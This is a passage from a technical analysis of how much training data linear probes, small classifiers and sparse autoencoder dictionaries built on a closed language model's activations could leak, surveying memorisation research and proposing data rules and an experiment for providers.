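A rough calculation shows how easily one training activation can be detected from a probe. Suppose all n training activations have equal weight and, apart from a common part that the subtraction removes, point in unrelated directions. The cosine between the probe and each of these activations is then about 1/√n in size. For an unrelated activation, the cosine's size is typically about 1/√d, or 0.011 in the running example. Someone who already has a candidate activation could therefore tell whether the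 probe was trained on it if n is a few hundred, but not once n approaches 8,192. This leak is small because a thief would need the closed model to produce the candidate.

### Small networks trained on few examples

Some researchers use small neural networks as probes, and these retain much more. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (Oz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers with one hidden layer of 500 units. Each was trained on vectors of 768 numbers that public vision models had computed from 100 photographs of food or wildlife, so its inputs resembled activations. Most of the two-class classifiers labelled more than 95% of new photographs correctly. Oz and colleagues recovered close copies of many of the training vectors from the classifiers' parameters, then used the vision models to turn them back into recognisable pictures.

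The method relies on a result similar to the one for linear probes, in which the trained parameters approximate a weighted sum with one term per training example. Each parameter supplies one equation, and each example adds d + 1 unknowns, its vector and its weight. A network with W hidden units has about Wd parameters, so

equations / unknowns ≈ W / n

The ratio was 5 for these classifiers. For a linear probe it is only 1/n, which may be why the method worked poorly on linear models. Recovery also became harder as the training set grew, although it still worked to some extent with 2,000 examples.

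Stopping training early wouldn't do much to prevent recovery. In one test, recovery levelled off after about 2,000 training steps, while accuracy on new photographs kept improving until step 10,000. Removing the penalty on parameter size makes recovery much harder, but it can also make the classifier worse.

A provider could therefore approve, with little worry, linear probes trained on a few thousand varied examples, and require far more training examples than hidden units for anything larger.

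### When a decoder vector becomes a copy

A dictionary can store many activations, and honest training would make it do so if the data were limited enough. If there are no more distinct activations than latents, each activation can have its own latent, with a decoder vector that points in exactly that activation's direction and an encoder that responds to little else. Every activation can then be reconstructed almost perfectly with one latent active.

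The original sparsity penalty actually favours this solution. If the decoder vectors have length 1 and the scores are never negative, then

z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ ≥ ‖x̂ − c‖

The two sides are equal only when all the active decoder vectors point in the same direction. A latent that copies an activation therefore reconstructs it with the lowest possible penalty.

With billions of varied activations, copying becomes a poor use of a latent. A copy removes the error on one activation, whereas a latent for a pattern that 10,000 tokens share reduces the error on all of them. In the simplest form of training, each token on which latent i is active changes its decoder vector by

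vᵢ ← vᵢ + 2η zᵢ (x − x̂)

where η is the learning rate. A finished decoder vector is thus its starting value plus a weighted sum of reconstruction errors, much as a probe is a weighted sum of activations. Developers mostly use more elaborate update rules, which distort the sum, but the contributions still come only from tokens that activated the latent. If these came from a million different texts, the vector is a blend. If they all came from one text, the vector consists of that text's errors and a random starting value.

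The number of training activations per latent gives a first idea of which case is more likely. The table adds two dictionaries to those whose capacity was calculated above. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that the GPT-4o dictionary was trained on 136 billion tokens, each used once. The dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) were trained on 8 billion tokens run through Pythia-160M, a small open model.

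| Model | Latents | Training activations | Activations per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 8 billion | 244,000 |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 million | 136 billion | 65,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 | 500 million | 3,800 |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion | 2,500 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32,768 | 5 million | 150 |

Since 64 latents of the GPT-4o dictionary are active on each token, the average latent was active on about 4 million tokens during training. Wholesale copying of activations is impossible at these ratios, but the rarest latents could have been active on far fewer tokens than the average.

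### Memorisation in autoencoders and toy models

In older experiments, autoencoders with far more capacity than data reproduced their training images. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018) describes ordinary autoencoders that turned unfamiliar images into training images. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained an autoencoder on 500 small photographs until the error fell below 10⁻⁸, then repeatedly fed its output back in as input. Damaged photographs usually turned back into the originals. When they started from 40,000 photographs the network had never seen, they found no end points other than training photographs. Anyone with the network could have recovered its data by starting the same process from random noise.

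This retrieval works only if the network reproduces its training data almost perfectly, because each stored image has to come out unchanged. Large dictionaries reproduce their training activations far less accurately. The risk of retrieval is greatest for a dictionary trained for a long time on very few activations.

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens between these extremes. They generated artificial data with 10,000 features, each present in one example in 1,000, and trained a tiny model to compress each example into two numbers and then reconstruct it. When trained on few examples, the model gave each example its own direction, with the directions spaced evenly around a circle. When trained on thousands, it represented five of the features and mostly ignored the others. At training set sizes in between,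 its error on new examples rose before falling again, a pattern called double descent.

Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the experiment in a comment published with the paper. The model switched to features at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original. When Jermyn varied how rare the features were, the model switched once each feature had appeared about 10 times. Jermyn also repeated one example within a set of 30,000. Two or three repeats made no difference, but with five, the model stored that example in place of one of its five features.

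Neither number is a safe threshold for a dictionary. The toy model had two hidden units and went through its data 50,000 times, whereas a dictionary has many thousands of latents and often sees each activation once. The rule of 10 appearances also fitted less well with more hidden units. The finding about repetition probably matters more, because real text contains many duplicates.

Evidence from real dictionaries supports this. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) finds that sparse autoencoders memorise the most common short sequences of tokens. Very common tokens get their own latents, while rarer ones share. Honest training may therefore best retain typical activations for common words, which are useless to a thief, and least retain those for unusual private text.

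### Training methods that copy activations deliberately

Some honest methods write raw activations into the dictionary as a normal step. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's early study of dictionaries, did this to revive latents that had stopped activating. At four points during training, the program picked a training activation for each of these latents, favouring activations that the dictionary reconstructed worst. It rescaled that activation to length 1 to make the latent's new decoder vector, and used a shorter copy as the new encoder vector.

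The last of these replacements came at step 100,000 of a million, and training then used over 7 billion more activations. Latents that became active moved away from the copies, but any that stayed inactive would have kept the direction of a training activation, though not its length, in the finished file. A provider that offers this method should delete inactive latents before release. Random replacement values would avoid the copies, but they worked less well in Bricken and colleagues' tests.

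*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) builds the whole dictionary from activations. It adds an activation whenever the existing entries reconstruct it too poorly, and labels each entry with the prompt and token that produced it. A million activations of Llama-3.1-70B yielded a dictionary of 17,939 entries, every one a rescaled activation. On two small Pythia models, such dictionaries generally reconstructed activations better than the earliest type of sparse autoencoder but worse than TopK. They did much worse on Gemma 2. For vision models, *Archetypal SAE* (2025) only requires each decoder vector to be a weighted average of training activations, which makes separate training runs agree more closely.

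These results weaken one argument for releasing large dictionaries, which is that a payload big enough to fill the file would ruin the dictionary. A decoder made entirely of raw activations can work reasonably well. In the running example, it would hold 131,072 activations, half the format limit. A thief would still need an encoder that works with them, and wouldn't be entirely free to choose the activations, because they have to cover the model's behaviour. But good reconstruction scores wouldn't rule out copying.

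### Latents that respond to one text

A latent that activates on a single document is often not a sign of retention. In many of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, latents formed two groups. Nearly all the latents that responded to roughly one token in 100,000 had a recognisable meaning, but almost none of those that responded to about one in 10 million did.

When the researcher Neel Nanda replicated the work, more than half the latents were rare, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder vector. One input activated 95% of them. Latents that had each memorised a different text wouldn't behave like that. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, suggests that training never found a useful direction for the rare latents' decoder vectors.

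A latent's absence from other dictionaries doesn't show that it memorised something, because honestly trained dictionaries also differ from each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared nine dictionaries trained with different random seeds and found that many of the unmatched latents activated more often than the shared ones. A provider that deleted every unmatched latent would lose many ordinary ones.

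A latent can also respond narrowly because the closed model itself memorised some text. Bricken and colleagues found a chain of latents that followed a stock disclaimer from software licences, word by word. The disclaimer had probably appeared many times in the language model's training data. An outsider could use such latents to learn which passages a closed model has memorised, even if the dictionary copied no activation.

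### Rules for the data and the finished file

A provider could start by requiring a minimum number of distinct activations per latent. A minimum of 1,000 would admit every dictionary in the table except the one for Llama-3.1-70B. The running example would need 131 million tokens, which Goodfire's machine could process in under three hours. Nobody has shown that 1,000 is enough, but a provider can set the minimum high without much difficulty. The rule prevents wholesale copying, but it doesn't prevent copying by methods like ITDA or the copying of texts that occur many times.

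Repetition therefore needs its own limit, which the provider can set by removing duplicate texts and using each activation only once. This shouldn't make the dictionary worse, since Bricken and colleagues found that avoiding repeats was important for good results.

Removing duplicate texts does not remove openings that different texts share. In a standard language model, an activation depends only on its own token and the text before it. If every customer conversation begins with the same confidential instructions from the provider, those instructions produce the same activations each time, even if the conversations differ later. The training data from a million conversations would then contain those activations a million times. The provider should leave shared openings out of the training data or include them only once.

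The third rule is to delete latents that are active on too few sources. The provider should count separate documents or customers rather than tokens, treating near-copies as one. Bricken and colleagues took 250 activations from each text, so one text could activate a latent 250 times. A minimum of 20 customers, for example, would remove any latent that responds only to one person's conversations.

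Deletion can't remove all of a text's influence, because the text also affects latents it shares with other texts. Retraining without the unusual texts may not solve this either. Wen and colleagues cite a "privacy onion effect", in which removing the most exposed examples does not end the exposure that memorisation causes.

Levi (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, proved that if a training method learns well on every distribution of data, someone can design a distribution from which an attacker who knows how it was built can recover a constant fraction of the training examples. Ordinary text is very different from these worst cases, so the theorem doesn't imply that normal dictionaries leak. But a researcher who chooses the training texts has some of that attacker's power, even when the training recipe is fixed. A provider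 would be safer mixing the researcher's texts into a large, varied collection of its own.

### Comparing decoder vectors with training data

An experiment on an open model could show how much honestly trained dictionaries copy from their training activations. Researchers would train dictionaries of 16,384 latents on 10,000 activations, then 100,000, and so on up to a billion. For each training set, they would hold out an equally large set of activations from other documents. After subtracting the average activation, they would look for the closest match to each decoder vector in the training set and in the held-out set.

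If a dictionary copied nothing, about half of its decoder vectors should have their closest match in the training data rather than in the other collection. With 16,384 latents, chance alone would rarely push that share outside 49% to 51% if the latents are roughly independent. Ordinary fitting might also raise the share slightly, so the researchers should check the cosines too. A copied vector has a cosine close to 1 with one training activation and a clearly lower cosine with everything in the other collection. The two collections must be the same size, because a larger one offers more chances of a close match, and they must not share near-duplicates.

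Matching single vectors would miss an activation spread over several latents. Wen and colleagues use a definition of memorisation that suggests a second measurement: how much more often a model is right about an example if that example was in its training data. For a dictionary, the equivalent is

retention of x = average error on x without x in training − average error on x with it

Each average covers several random seeds. The researchers could plant invented private texts 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times, and run each test with and without replacing silent latents.

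If both measures fell to zero above some number of activations per latent, providers could use that number as their minimum. If texts planted 10 times still left copies after training on a billion activations, removing duplicates would matter more than adding data. If texts planted only once still left copies at that scale, a provider couldn't safely release a dictionary trained on customers' conversations, no matter who trained it.
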